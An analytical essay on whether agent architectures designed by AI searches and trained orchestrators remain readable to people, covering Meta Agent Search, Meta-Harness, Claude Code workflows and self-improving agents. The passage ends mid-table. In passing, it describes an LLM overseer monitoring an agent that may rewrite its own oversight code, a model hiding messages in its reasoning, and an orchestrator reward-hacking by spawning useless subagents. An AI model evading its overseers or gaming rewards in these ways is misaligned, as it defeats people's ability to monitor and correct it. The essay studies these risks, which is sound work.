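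The agent then files each expert's comment under that expert's role. Since all three have the same role, each comment overwrites the one before, and only the last survives. Finally, to remove redundancy, the agent splits the merged feedback into single words and puts them in a Python set, which discards repeated words and does not keep the order. The refinement component therefore receives, under the heading "Structured Feedback", a jumble of words. (Hu and colleagues renamed some variables for print, and one line of the printed version would crash, so the program they ran must have differed slightly.)

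This partly supports the view, because anyone who knows Python can find these faults by reading the code, with no special tools. They could then correct the few faulty lines, rerun the agent and learn whether real experts would have helped. Nobody can do anything comparable with a large neural network's weights.

But these faults were in the search's highest-scoring design, and the designer had reviewed its code twice, with instructions to check that it worked as intended. Hu and colleagues also inspected the generated programs, but for harm rather than mistakes. They present the agent's complex feedback as an innovation and suggest that GPT-3.5 needs such feedback because it is poor at evaluating answers. The printed code gives little support to that conclusion, though it is a natural one to draw from the names in the code.

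Readers can work out what the three experts do only by reading the code carefully, and even then they can't tell why the agent scored well. The emptysqua.re review proposes removing the experts one at a time to see whether the complexity is "load-bearing or decorative", and later researchers have run similar tests on other systems.

### Meta-Harness and the inspection of overfitting

Meta Agent Search reduced each design's performance to a number, and Hu and colleagues left the analysis of detailed running logs for future work. *Meta-Harness*, a search over harnesses by Lee and colleagues, adds that analysis. Its designer, Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, opened a median of 82 files per round before proposing anything in the most demanding setting.

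On a set of classification tasks, such as predicting criminal charges from case descriptions, the median harness scored 50.0% when the designer could read the full traces. The median was 34.6% when the designer had only code and scores, and adding model-written summaries raised it only to 34.9%. A designer can evidently learn a lot from a readable record of a run, and a person presumably can too.

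On fresh test questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on these tasks, against 40.9% for the best hand-made one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. It also scored higher on average on nine datasets not used in the search. Two papers from October 2026 already use the method as a standard tool. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) bases its main experiments on *Meta-Harness*, and *HERO* (2026) adapts it to four benchmarks with GPT-5 as the designer.

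Lee and colleagues make a more specific claim about readability than Hu and colleagues do. A search can overfit by finding a design that suits the test questions and little else. Lee and colleagues say overfitting is easier to spot in code, because a reader will notice "brittle if-chains or hard-coded class mappings". They also believe that coding models tend to write coherent algorithms in the first place.

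In one experiment, on the coding benchmark TerminalBench-2, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final evaluation. They argue that this is common practice for that benchmark and that splitting such a small set would have weakened the search. The resulting harness passed 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the better of the two designs the search started from. Because they had no separate test set, they looked for overfitting by reading the harnesses and by running automatic searches for text copied from particular tasks.

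Such a check would catch a harness that contained an answer, but it would be much less likely to catch one fitted to the 89 tasks through ordinary-looking choices, such as how many times to retry a command or how much output to show the model. A reader who sees one of these numbers in the code can't tell that it came from trying dozens of alternatives on the same questions. Reading the code can find crude overfitting, but finding the rest still requires fresh test questions. Later audits of published design runs look at how often designers do something cruder than this.

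### Scripts that Claude writes for one job

Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which Anthropic released in late May 2026, put architectures written as code into ordinary use, without the search. The user describes a job, and Claude writes a JavaScript program that divides it among subagents, which are separate model sessions with their own instructions. Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, describes this as moving the plan into code. Without a script, Claude decides what to do next after each result, so there is no complete plan to read beforehand.

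The documentation's sample script, which looks for parts of a website that lack a login check, is about a dozen lines long. One call lists the files, another starts a subagent to audit each file, and the last line returns the findings. A script for the iron review could be nearly as short, with one subagent per study for the bias check and another that tries to refute each verdict.

In the command-line version, a user can see and do the following:

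- **Before the run**, a prompt lists the planned phases. The user can start the run, refuse it, read the script or open it in an editor.
- **During the run**, a progress view shows each phase and its subagents. For any subagent, the user can open the full prompt, the recent actions and the result. They can also stop or restart it.
- **After the run**, the script remains in a file. The user can compare it with the script of an earlier run, edit it and relaunch it, or save it as a command that colleagues can use too.

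Scripts may not read the clock or generate random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to subagents. The subagents' answers can still vary between fresh runs, but the architecture stays the same. This partly makes up for a planner's lack of a track record, because someone who saves the iron workflow and reuses it for vitamin D and zinc will gradually learn how good it is.

Whether anyone reads the script depends on the settings. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before every run, unless the user has waived this for a particular saved or built-in workflow. In auto mode, it asks only at the first launch, and that approval covers later launches, including those of scripts Claude has not yet written. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends auto mode for the best experience. A user who follows that advice may be shown only the first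 plan before it runs.

Auto mode still has a classifier review what the subagents do. Claude Code identifies their instructions to the classifier as coming from a script, so the classifier doesn't treat them as user requests. This limits what a badly designed workflow can do, but it doesn't help anybody understand the design. The script also cannot pause for a person's decision, so someone who wants to check the screened iron studies before the synthesis has to run the stages as separate workflows.

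Anthropic's largest example is the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of subagents wrote roughly 750,000 lines of code, with two reviewing agents for each file, and the project took eleven days from the first change to the merge. The new version passed 99.8% of the existing tests, though it was not yet in production when Anthropic described it. No person could have read that much code in the time, so any confidence in the result had to come mainly from the tests and the reviewing agents, even if the scripts that organised the work were short and clear.

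### Watching the system run

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, rely less on reading a design than on watching it work. Their system has no separate designer. The best version of the agent so far looks through the archive of earlier versions, thinks of an improvement and edits the agent's own code. To choose the best version, they give each one a score:

$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

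Here *s* is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, *c* the cost of a problem in dollars and *t* the time in seconds. If the agent runs out of time, its result is halved. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of real software problems that the agent solved rose from 17% to 53%. The test used only 50 problems and the share varied a lot between rounds (27% in the round before it reached 53%), but the later versions were clearly better. Among other changes, the agent had given itself better tools for editing files.

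Robeyns and colleagues argue that a key protection for such a system is observability, meaning that people can see everything it does. Their web interface shows the agent's reasoning, its actions and each call to a subagent. People can't watch all of this constantly, so a second language model, the overseer, checks the record every 30 seconds by default. It can send the agent a warning, or cancel its work if it has gone badly off course. The overseer can run on a different model from the agent's. Robeyns and colleagues also suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark, so that a version has to pass them before it may edit the next one.

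Observability covers what happens when an architecture runs, which its code does not show. For the bias check in the iron script, the record of a run contains the verdict on each study and the reasons in the model's output. A reviewer can compare this record with the instruction in the script to check whether the component followed it.

The argument holds only if what the model writes is a fair guide to what it is doing. Robeyns and colleagues think this is reasonable to expect of their agent because its improvements never change the model's weights. They say it is difficult, though not impossible, for a model with fixed weights to hide messages in its written reasoning. They call observability alone "clearly inadequate" for a system that also updates its weights.

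Lee and colleagues describe developing the harness and weights together as a natural next step. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a method that trains a small model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness, including the code that evaluates its work. The observability argument therefore covers Meta Agent Search, *Meta-Harness* and dynamic workflows, in which the search or script doesn't change the weights, but it doesn't cover newer systems that change both.

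Even when its weights are fixed, an agent may be allowed to rewrite its own overseer. Robeyns and colleagues let their agent improve all of its starting code, including the oversight mechanisms.

### What readable code leaves out

Even a clear line of code can have an effect that its reader misses. The sample script for website audits ends with a command that drops empty results, and a subagent returns an empty result if it fails. If a script for the iron review ended the same way and two subagents failed while checking forty studies, it would return thirty-eight verdicts without mentioning the other two studies. The documentation explains the command, and the progress view would show the failures. But somebody who read only the script and the final answer could easily think the review had covered every study, because the line doesn't show that failed subagents return empty results.

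Longer programs have more such connections, and writing designs in a programming language does not keep them short. Meta Agent Search can in theory produce any design, including incomprehensible ones, because Python is Turing-complete, which means roughly that it can express any computation. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, let alone whether its answers will be good.

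This matters less for a 65-line program than for a large one. The discovered agents were short because the framework handled routine work and the search ran for at most 30 rounds. Lee and colleagues limited each harness to a single file, while Robeyns and colleagues let their agent edit its whole codebase. In each case, the people who set up the search decided whether to limit size. Anthropic likewise caps a workflow at 1,000 subagents and, by default, advises Claude to aim for fewer than ten. Limits like these help, although the number of subagents is a poor measure of how hard it is to follow what they do together.

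The model calls present a different problem, which reading the code more carefully doesn't solve. When a line of code calls a model to judge a study's risk of bias, a reviewer can see from the code what input the model will get and where its answer will go, but the judging happens inside the model. Most of the work in such an architecture happens in these calls, and only the arrangement around them is readable.

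Hu and colleagues' results suggest how much the underlying model can matter. They ran agents from the ARC search on other models without changing the code. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", which had been the best on GPT-3.5, solved 38.7% of the puzzles, slightly fewer than the 39.3% solved by a hand-made design. Another discovered agent, with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement, solved 48.3%. A reviewer could not have learned from the code alone which agent would do better.

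Robeyns and colleagues found something similar on hard mathematics and science questions. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two sets by itself, while their initial agent, which could hand questions to o3-mini, averaged 76%. They suspect that components meant to encourage reasoning can interrupt a model that already reasons well, though someone reading those components would probably have expected them to help.

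### Predicting a system without reading it

Ivan Vendrov has questioned whether readable code is the best guide to what a system will do. He said that a system trained for a known outcome may be easier to predict than thousands of lines of code.

Suppose developers trained a single network to match the conclusions of published reviews of supplements. Anybody could guess its answer to a typical question without being able to read the network, since the answer would be roughly what the published reviews concluded. Similarly, a mediocre chess player can be confident that a strong program will win without knowing any of its moves in advance. A reviewer who spent a week tracing 5,000 lines of workflow code might be less sure what the workflow would answer.

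I find no good reason to reject this for typical questions.

For those, the score is probably the better guide. But an architecture found by a search also has a known outcome, which is the score the search selected for. A reviewer can make Vendrov's kind of prediction about the architecture and also read its code.

Predictions from the outcome also work only when the measured outcome is the one people care about. For example, someone who knew the rewards of the ordinarily trained loan model in the *MONA* experiments could have predicted that it would decide well and rarely mention nationality, but not that it would use tone as a substitute.

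The three experts in the ARC agent were easy to misread even in a 65-line program, so Vendrov's worry about programs of thousands of lines is reasonable. But code lets a reviewer experiment by changing one line, rerunning the system on the same questions and comparing the answers.

Reading the code is most useful for questions that a benchmark seldom includes. In the iron review, for instance, a reader can see before any run that the question may drift without any component detecting it. A high average score on typical questions would not reveal this.

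## The view that competition for results wears legibility away

Reading the iron review's code helps only while its components still do roughly what their instructions describe. The third view of AI-designed systems holds that they will stop doing so because developers compete on results.

Ought hopes that systems will stay legible, but it describes how competition for results can make them less so. Developers start with a sensible division of a task, pick one measure of the whole system's success, and adjust every component to raise it. The measure rises, but soon people can no longer interpret the components separately. Ought expects developers of most digital systems to face strong pressure to do this at some point.

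The history of machine learning gives this view some support. Vision and language systems once had separate stages designed by people. End-to-end systems, in which training adjusts everything at once to improve the final result, then replaced them. In 2022 Ought wrote that the structured systems were much worse in these areas and that it was unclear how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks.

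### How a component loses its meaning

Suppose the bias check and the synthesis in the iron review were both small trained models. The check rates each study's risk of bias from 0 to 10, and the synthesis uses the ratings to weight the studies. The developers now train the two together and reward agreement with published reviews.

If published reviews rely on large trials, the bias check can raise the score by giving large trials lower bias ratings, whether or not their methods are sound. The rating then reflects both bias and size, so a reviewer who compares a rating of 2 with the paper can't tell whether it is wrong. If a maintainer replaces the check with one that rates only bias, the score will fall because the synthesis is tuned to the mixed ratings.

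In principle the drift could go much further, because the final score doesn't limit what the intermediate numbers mean. A check that rated every sound study 10 and every unsound study 0 would lead to the same answers as before if the synthesis reversed the scale.

Ought's example of this is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without hard-coded rules. It has three neural networks:

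$$s_0 = h(o), \qquad s_{k+1} = g(s_k, a_k), \qquad (p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)$$

The representation network *h* turns an observation *o*, such as the current board, into an internal state. The dynamics network *g* takes a state and a move and produces the next state. The prediction network *f* takes a state and estimates how good it is (*v*) and which moves to consider (*p*).

This looks like a system of parts with clear roles, and *g* looks like a model of how the game works. But training adjusts all three networks together so that they choose good moves and agree with one another. Nothing requires a state to describe a board. To see why, take any reversible scrambling *T* of the states and change the networks to match:

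$$h' = T \circ h, \qquad g'(s,a) = T\big(g(T^{-1}(s),a)\big), \qquad f' = f \circ T^{-1}$$

The predictions are the same either way, so training for good predictions doesn't favor the readable version. "Dynamics network" fairly describes *g*'s role in the program, but that doesn't mean a person could find the rules of chess in it.

Systems made of English instructions and code have some protection that MuZero lacks. If the synthesis step uses an ordinary language model that nobody has retrained, the model will interpret "high risk of bias" in the usual sense, so a check that reversed the scale would ruin the answers. Milder drift is still possible, because a designer can try forty wordings of the check and keep the one with the best final score. The protection against severe drift depends on at least one side of each exchange staying fixed.

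### A search that charges nothing for confusion

Selection can also make a system hard to follow even if every component keeps its meaning. The usual objective doesn't measure readability, and far more arrangements of a program are confusing than clear, so a search over many designs will tend to find some confusing ones.

Cost gives a rough idea of what happens to a property that the score leaves out. El and colleagues ran the search loop with each of their three rules for choosing which past designs the designer sees, and scored the results on accuracy. Under every rule, the new designs cost more per question on average than the hand-made ones. They didn't measure readability, but the loop did no more to preserve it than to keep cost down.

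If a search produces 60 versions of the iron review, 10 of them are easy to read, and readability is unrelated to score, the winner has a one in six chance of being readable. Someone who insists on a readable design has to take the best of 10 instead of the best of 60. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 60 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 about 1.5. With a standard deviation of three points, insisting on readability lowers the expected score by a little over two points.

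Some of that loss is an illusion, because the top score in a large batch is partly luck. On MMLU, a test covering many school and professional subjects, the designs El and colleagues chose averaged 75 to 77% on the questions used in the search and 66 to 68% on fresh ones. The fresh questions may have been harder, so luck may not explain the whole drop. A developer who compares designs on a single benchmark will still see the two-point difference, and so will that developer's competitors.

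Adding legibility to the score would help, but a search that moves in small steps could still get stuck. For example, the review might have acquired a funding check, an exception for small trials, and a rule that partly cancels the exception. One well-defined bias check could replace all three, but removing them one at a time lowers the score at every stage. A designer that writes whole programs can replace them all at once, and Meta Agent Search keeps poor designs in its archive, so neither has to improve at every step. *MoMHa*'s designer makes one structural change per round, so it is more likely to get stuck. The small steps that MONA calls for carry the same risk.

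### When automated design repays its cost

Competition can wear legibility away through automated design only if automated design is worth paying for. El and colleagues tested this with the same two models as Hu and colleagues, running each search three times. The table shows average results on fresh questions, in the units Hu and colleagues used.

| Domain | Best hand-made design | Designer sees all past designs | Designer sees only the starting designs | Designer sees the seven best |
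|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Many school and professional subjects | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |

Showing the designer all its earlier work, as Hu and colleagues did, worked worse on average than showing it none. So the early searches probably benefited little from their own history.

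To compare costs, let $C_0$ be the cost of the search, *c* the cost of answering one question with the new design, and *a* the share of questions it gets right. Let $c_h$ and $a_h$ be the same quantities for the hand-made design. After *n* questions, the new design has cost $(C_0 + nc)/(na)$ per correct answer, and the hand-made one $c_h/a_h$. Setting these equal gives the number of questions at which the search has paid for itself:

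$$n = \frac{C_0}{c_h\,\dfrac{a}{a_h} - c}$$

If the new design raises the cost per question by a larger factor than it raises accuracy, the denominator is negative and the search never pays for itself. El and colleagues found a break-even point, at about 15,000 questions, only for reading comprehension and for the school and professional subjects, and only when the designer saw just the starting designs. The most telling case is mathematics, where accuracy rose by more than a third under the two better rules but the cost per question rose by an even larger factor.

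This weakens the third view for small systems. Few people will ask 15,000 questions of a system that reviews iron supplements, so nobody has a financial reason to search for a better design. But the calculation treats the hand-made designs as free because they came from published research, and a company that needs something new would have to pay people to design it. Some users will also pay almost anything for a more accurate answer, especially about their health. Because the models are also old, El and colleagues' numbers are weaker evidence that automated design is uneconomic today than that elaborate designs can cost more than they are worth.

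### Training a model to do the designing

A search has to be repeated for each new kind of task. Developers can avoid this by training a model to design well in general, so that it writes a new architecture for each question with little computation. Such a model, usually called an orchestrator, decides how to split a task and which other models get the pieces.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a small model, the Conductor, to direct much larger ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Conductor has 7 billion parameters. For each question, it writes up to five steps, each specifying an instruction in plain language, the model that should carry it out, and the earlier results that model may see. For a programming problem, it might have one model devise an algorithm and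 another, shown that algorithm, write the code.

The Conductor gets a reward of 0 if a program can't parse its workflow, 0.5 if the workflow runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. Nielsen and colleagues trained it on 960 problems, with no reward for splitting tasks sensibly or writing accurate instructions. It still learned to use planners and checkers, and to write short workflows for factual questions and longer ones for hard programming problems.

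The Conductor was supervised only on the outcomes of its designs, and the designs stayed in English. The likely reason is the protection described earlier. Training changed the Conductor but not the models that carry out its instructions, so instructions in a private code would have failed because those models had never learned it.

One of Nielsen and colleagues' extensions weakens this protection, because it lets the Conductor choose itself as a worker. The same model then writes and reads the instructions, so training changes how it does both. This is closer to MuZero's situation. Nielsen and colleagues don't describe any drift in the language, but the extension used only a short extra round of training. Longer training of this kind would be a good place to look for drift.

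Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, works on a larger scale. In its announcement of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the reward that trained the orchestrator:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it can otherwise end up doing everything itself. An orchestrator can satisfy that term by creating many subagents with no meaningful division of labour, which the Kimi Team calls reward hacking, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term measures the quality of the final result. The weights on the first two terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only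 on the final result.

The Kimi Team also kept the subagents frozen. When a swarm gets a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which subagent was at fault, and a right answer doesn't mean that every subagent did its job. Training everything together would have assigned credit and blame almost at random and made training unstable. The developers therefore had good reasons, unconnected with legibility, not to train the subagents. Joint training was unattractive in at least this case, though the sceptical view tends to assume that it is always available and always better.

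The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Kimi K2.5 as the most openly documented industrial example of trained orchestration it covers. Outsiders still can't reproduce it because full details of the optimiser, data and ablations are missing. A reviewer can read the subtasks in a run but can't examine the training that led the orchestrator to choose them.

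Sakana AI has since turned the Conductor into a product. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. Fugu-Ultra, the slower one, still writes workflows in plain language. The faster one, Fugu, writes no plan. Its language model reads the conversation, and a small added network turns the model's internal state into a score for each available worker. The worker with the best score gets the next turn.

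| System | What training changes | What a reviewer can read | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | The orchestrator | Instructions, workers and who sees what | Valid format and a correct final answer |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator | Subtasks and the results that come back | By the end, only the final result |
| Fugu-Ultra | The orchestrator | Instructions, workers and who sees what | Valid format and a correct final answer |
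| Fugu | The selection network and a few of the orchestrator's settings | Which worker acted at each turn | How well workers score on single tasks, then whether the whole task succeeds |

With Fugu, the record no longer includes the reasons for a choice. In one programming task, GPT-5.5 hit a conflict while merging two pieces of code, and Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which resolved it. Sakana AI interprets the switch as bringing in a specialist debugger. That may well be right, but it is an interpretation made after the run, since Fugu wrote nothing about debugging.

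Customers see even less, because Sakana AI presents both versions as if each were a single model, so that users don't have to design or run a workflow. This is convenient, but it means customers may not ordinarily see the plan inside the product, even if it is perfectly readable.

### Structure or extra computation

These systems beat single models on many benchmarks, but they also use more computation per question. If the extra computation explains the gain, a single model given the same amount could do as well, and competition might then lead developers to drop the workflow altogether. People would lose the parts they could read, even though no component had drifted.

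The Kimi Team reported that on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, one agent scored 60.6% and the swarm scored 78.4%. But a single agent that discarded its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%. A single agent could therefore get about four fifths of the swarm's advantage with a crude way of managing its memory.

The swarm does have a large advantage in speed. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, it reached a given level of quality three to four and a half times faster than a single agent. The Kimi Team limits a run by its "critical steps", counting only the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

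$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

If forty subagents each check one study for the iron review in five steps, the whole check uses six critical steps, including one for the orchestrator. A single agent would use about 200. The total work is nearly the same, so two systems with equal budgets in critical steps may use very different amounts of computation.

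Nielsen and colleagues come closer to a fair test. They let each worker model revise its own answer up to five times and compared the results with those of the Conductor, whose workflows averaged three steps. The Conductor scored higher on every task in that comparison, at a lower cost. Dividing the work was better here than repeated self-revision, which is only one way to use extra computation.

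Letting a single model reason for longer seems to replace a workflow for some tasks but not others. On a mathematics competition, GPT-5 scored 46.7% and the Conductor 66.7% under restricted conditions. With maximum budgets, they scored 90.8% and 93.3%, so the Conductor's lead fell from 20 points to 2.5. On a programming benchmark, its lead was four or five points in both settings. Averaged over all seven benchmarks with maximum budgets, the Conductor, which could call on GPT-5 and six other models, scored 77.3 and GPT-5 alone scored 74.8.

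Results for trained orchestration were more mixed in an outside test. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten orchestrators the same pool of subagents and 400 problems of eight kinds, from downloading batches of files to finding the cause of a computer failure. The orchestrators weren't allowed to solve anything themselves. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8, behind three of the four other open models, although its developers had trained it specifically to run swarms. It ran more subagents at once than any other model but didn't save the most time.

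Gao and colleagues also found that spending more did not reliably improve results on five of the eight kinds of problem. Weak orchestrators often spent on repeated work. The most common weakness was in combining the subagents' results.

*SwarmBench* tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both as an orchestrator and alone. The model averaged 33.1 with subagents and 23.8 without, but did worse with them at downloading files. The comparison is useful but unequal, since the orchestrator had more computation and could draw on other models. Gao and colleagues didn't test the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, on its own, so their results don't show whether it would have done better without a swarm.

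### The price of a readable plan

Fugu and Fugu-Ultra offer a rough comparison between a designer that writes its plans down and one that doesn't. Both come from Sakana AI and use similar workers. By the company's own figures, Fugu-Ultra scored higher on seven of eleven benchmarks, Fugu scored higher on three, and they tied on one. The largest difference was on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems, where Fugu-Ultra solved 73.7% and Fugu solved 59.0%.

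Fugu also did worse there than Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models it could choose, which scored 69.2% on its own. The Opus figure may come from its developer and a more helpful harness, so the real gap could be smaller. If Fugu did choose badly, there is no plan to check for the mistake.

Fugu-Ultra can also combine several workers on one request and takes longer, so none of this shows that readable plans improve results. But it does show one drawback of legibility, which is that writing a plan takes time. Fugu is fast largely because its orchestrator never has to write anything. A few extra seconds matter to someone waiting for a chatbot to reply but not in a literature review that takes an hour, so the pressure to drop the plan should be much weaker there.

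Nielsen and colleagues found evidence that the wording of a plan can contribute to performance. They trained a second Conductor with 3 billion parameters and compared it with their 7-billion-parameter version. Both learned to pick the same workers in the same proportions, but the larger one scored higher on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to its better instructions. If they are right, a system that kept only the choice of worker would lose this gain, along with the text that people can read.

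Gao and colleagues also improved orchestrators without training them. Their method, SwarmExp, uses records of earlier runs to extract skills, tricks and descriptions of each model's strengths, then adds these to the orchestrator's instructions. This improved results on several kinds of task. People can inspect lessons in this form. In the iron review, for example, one lesson might be that a certain model overlooks industry funding. A reviewer could check this against a few papers and delete it if it was wrong.

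The drawbacks of legibility seem to vary a great deal with what people want to read. Keeping the instructions between models in English has had few drawbacks so far, apart from taking some time, and may even help. Keeping every internal step of a vision system readable had such large drawbacks that researchers in the field gave up on it.

### The bitter lesson and workflows

Methods that rely on large amounts of search and learning eventually beat hand-designed methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. This pattern is called the "bitter lesson", after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. El and colleagues cite it to explain why researchers began to automate the design of agents.

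Eric Drexler replies that the lesson is about how people build and train models, and has little to do with how they use them. Researchers found that one simple kind of network, trained on a lot of data, beats a network with elaborate hand-made parts, but it doesn't follow that a complicated job needs only one step. A model that can do everything still needs different instructions for different tasks, and its generality makes specialised roles easy to create. Drexler asks why anyone would give up the transparency that separate roles offer if one model can design the workflow and fill every role in it.

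The evidence from orchestrators partly supports him. The worker models used by Nielsen and colleagues were among the most general of 2025, and dividing work among them still helped. Training on final results produced this division without anyone requiring it, which suggests that it reflected something about the problems.

But the bitter lesson now applies to workflows as well. Nielsen and colleagues and the Kimi Team set out to replace hand-designed workflows with learned ones, and Fugu has learned to choose workers but outputs no explanation of its choices. Drexler's distinction between the model and the workflow is much less helpful when a trained model produces the workflow. All that remains of his reply is that a learned workflow can still be readable, and developers can insist on that when they choose the form of the orchestrator's output.

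A strong single model can also make roles unnecessary. Robeyns and colleagues found that o3-mini did better alone than inside their agent. The single Kimi agent that cleared its own memory performed nearly as well as the swarm. Drexler would presumably say that people also want separate roles for legibility, and would keep them if performance were equal. It is less clear whether they would keep them if it meant losing three or four points.

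### Modules that nobody can retrain

Ivan Vendrov replied that reusable modules may win because many products can share the cost of training them. The new orchestrators support this view for a reason he didn't mention. Sakana AI's most important components are models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It cannot change their weights, so it cannot tune its whole system end to end, and it uses them through an interface that accepts ordinary language.

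Shared modules also discourage private codes. Sakana AI wants to add new workers as they appear and lets customers exclude particular providers. An instruction that worked only because of one model's quirk would fail when another model replaced that one. In an extra stage of training, Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor a different random selection of workers for each question. Afterwards it performed well even with a set of open models that it had rarely used before. This kind of training looks promising as a way to keep the ordinary meaning of instructions, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

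These protections are weaker for a company that owns all its models. Moonshot could have trained Kimi's orchestrator and subagents together, but didn't because it was difficult. Better methods for assigning credit might remove that difficulty. Vendrov was unsure how to classify a shared model fine-tuned for one product, since it starts as a general module but may end up fitted to that product's results.

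His argument also depends on how much a system is used, because a fixed cost matters less when it is spread over more questions, as El and colleagues' break-even calculation shows. A clinic that looks up supplements a few hundred times a year has good reason to use the same bias check as everyone else. A health app with ten million users can afford to tune its own, and if that check drifted, it would mislead far more people.

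## Whether the parts do what their names say

The three views disagree first on whether the names of a system's parts still fit after an AI has searched over designs. For example, a health app that tunes its bias check to please ten million users will probably still call it a bias check, even if it comes to do something else.

On Ought's view, names should fit where someone judged each change by its reasons, but they may not fit where a search kept designs for their scores. On Hu and colleagues' view, a name may be poor, but a person can work out what the part does by reading the code. The pessimistic view predicts that names will fit worse the longer a search runs, because the score doesn't measure whether each part keeps to its role.

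A part's name is weak evidence of what it does, since a designer can call it anything. Hu and colleagues found the generated name of one of their three best puzzle-solving agents confusing, so they renamed it the "Dynamic Memory and Refinement Agent". Two of their best mathematics agents have "Multimodal" in their names, although they solved written problems using a text-only model. A bad name does little harm when it describes a whole agent, but more when it describes a component, because people use names like "bias check" to decide which parts they can skip.

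### Remove it, replace it, change its input

A reader can test a part's name by writing down what should happen if the name is right, then checking whether it does. The prediction has to come first, because almost any result can look reasonable to someone who has already seen it.

1. Take the component out and let everything through. Which answers should change, and in which direction?
2. Put in something else that deserves the same name, such as a person's verdicts. If the name is right, little should change.
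3. Alter the input. Change a feature that the component should respond to, then separately change one that it should ignore.

Suppose someone does this to the bias check in the iron review, which gets 80 of 100 test questions right. All the results in this table are invented.

| Change | Prediction if the component checks for bias | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Run it again on 50 studies that passed | Nearly all pass again | 3 of 50 fail |
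| Let every study through | Fewer right answers | 71 of 100 right |
| Use a trained reviewer's verdicts instead | About as many right answers | 72 of 100 right |
| Rewrite the 50 studies so that participants knew what they were taking | Most now fail | 9 of 50 fail |
| Cut the number of participants tenfold and leave the methods alone | Nearly all still pass | 38 of 50 fail |

The changes other than removing the component show that it mostly screens for trial size. Removing it lowered the score as predicted, so that test alone would have suggested that it did what its name says. Screening for size may be why it scored well, if the published reviews in the answer key rely on large trials.

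The test can miss things. Removing a working bias check changes nothing if an earlier step already drops the same studies, or if no test question involves a bad trial. A component may also respond to some feature that nobody thought to alter.

*CARE* (2026) describes a similar procedure for finding faults in customer-service agents. After confirming a failure, the procedure replays the case where feasible, varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If the replays don't isolate a cause, it records the cause as multiple or unknown. The replays are meant to avoid training the model to work around a broken tool, but a reviewer could also use them to see what each part contributes.

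### What sixteen evolved agents gained and lost

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, took finished designs apart in much this way. They used four search methods (AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA) to improve two harnesses, testing each harness on both customer-service tasks for a bank and coding tasks in a terminal. Each of the sixteen searches ran for 20 rounds. The agents always used GPT-5.4, so only the harness changed. The designer could edit the source code of one harness, MiniSWE, but could change only the outer layers of the other, Codex, such as prompts and setup code.

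Wang and colleagues then ran the starting agents and the sixteen chosen designs on every task eight times. Average success rose in eleven of the sixteen designs, and the number of tasks solved at least once rose in ten. But each of the sixteen failed all eight attempts at some tasks that its starting agent had solved at least once. HyperAgents' MiniSWE agent for the bank raised average success by 5.2 points while gaining 13 tasks and losing ten.

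Some of this turnover must be luck. An agent that solves a task one time in eight will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time, so even the starting agent would appear to gain and lose tasks if it were compared with a second set of its own runs. Other changes are too large to be explained by luck. In one coding task, the starting agent lost a database log while inspecting it and never succeeded. The GEPA version copied the log first and succeeded seven times. In a task that involved reading text from machine instructions, two evolved agents fell from eight successes to four and five because they confused characters such as "o" and "0".

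One of the losses shows that an agent can fail to follow its instructions. AHE rewrote the Codex agent's prompt for the bank, and the new prompt includes "do not finish while any requested item is unresolved". In one task, a customer wants a checking account, a savings account and some funding. The starting agent succeeded five times in eight, but the evolved agent never did. In the failed run that Wang and colleagues examined, it opened the checking account and stopped.

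This agent's average success rose by 5.9 points across all the bank's tasks, so the instruction may well help elsewhere. But a reviewer who concluded from the instruction that the agent finishes everything would have been wrong in this customer's case.

### Testing the parts alone and together

For eight of the evolved agents, Wang and colleagues picked out two groups of changes and added each group separately to the starting agent. The table gives average success in percent.

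| Tasks, harness and method | Start | One part alone | Another part alone | Whole agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
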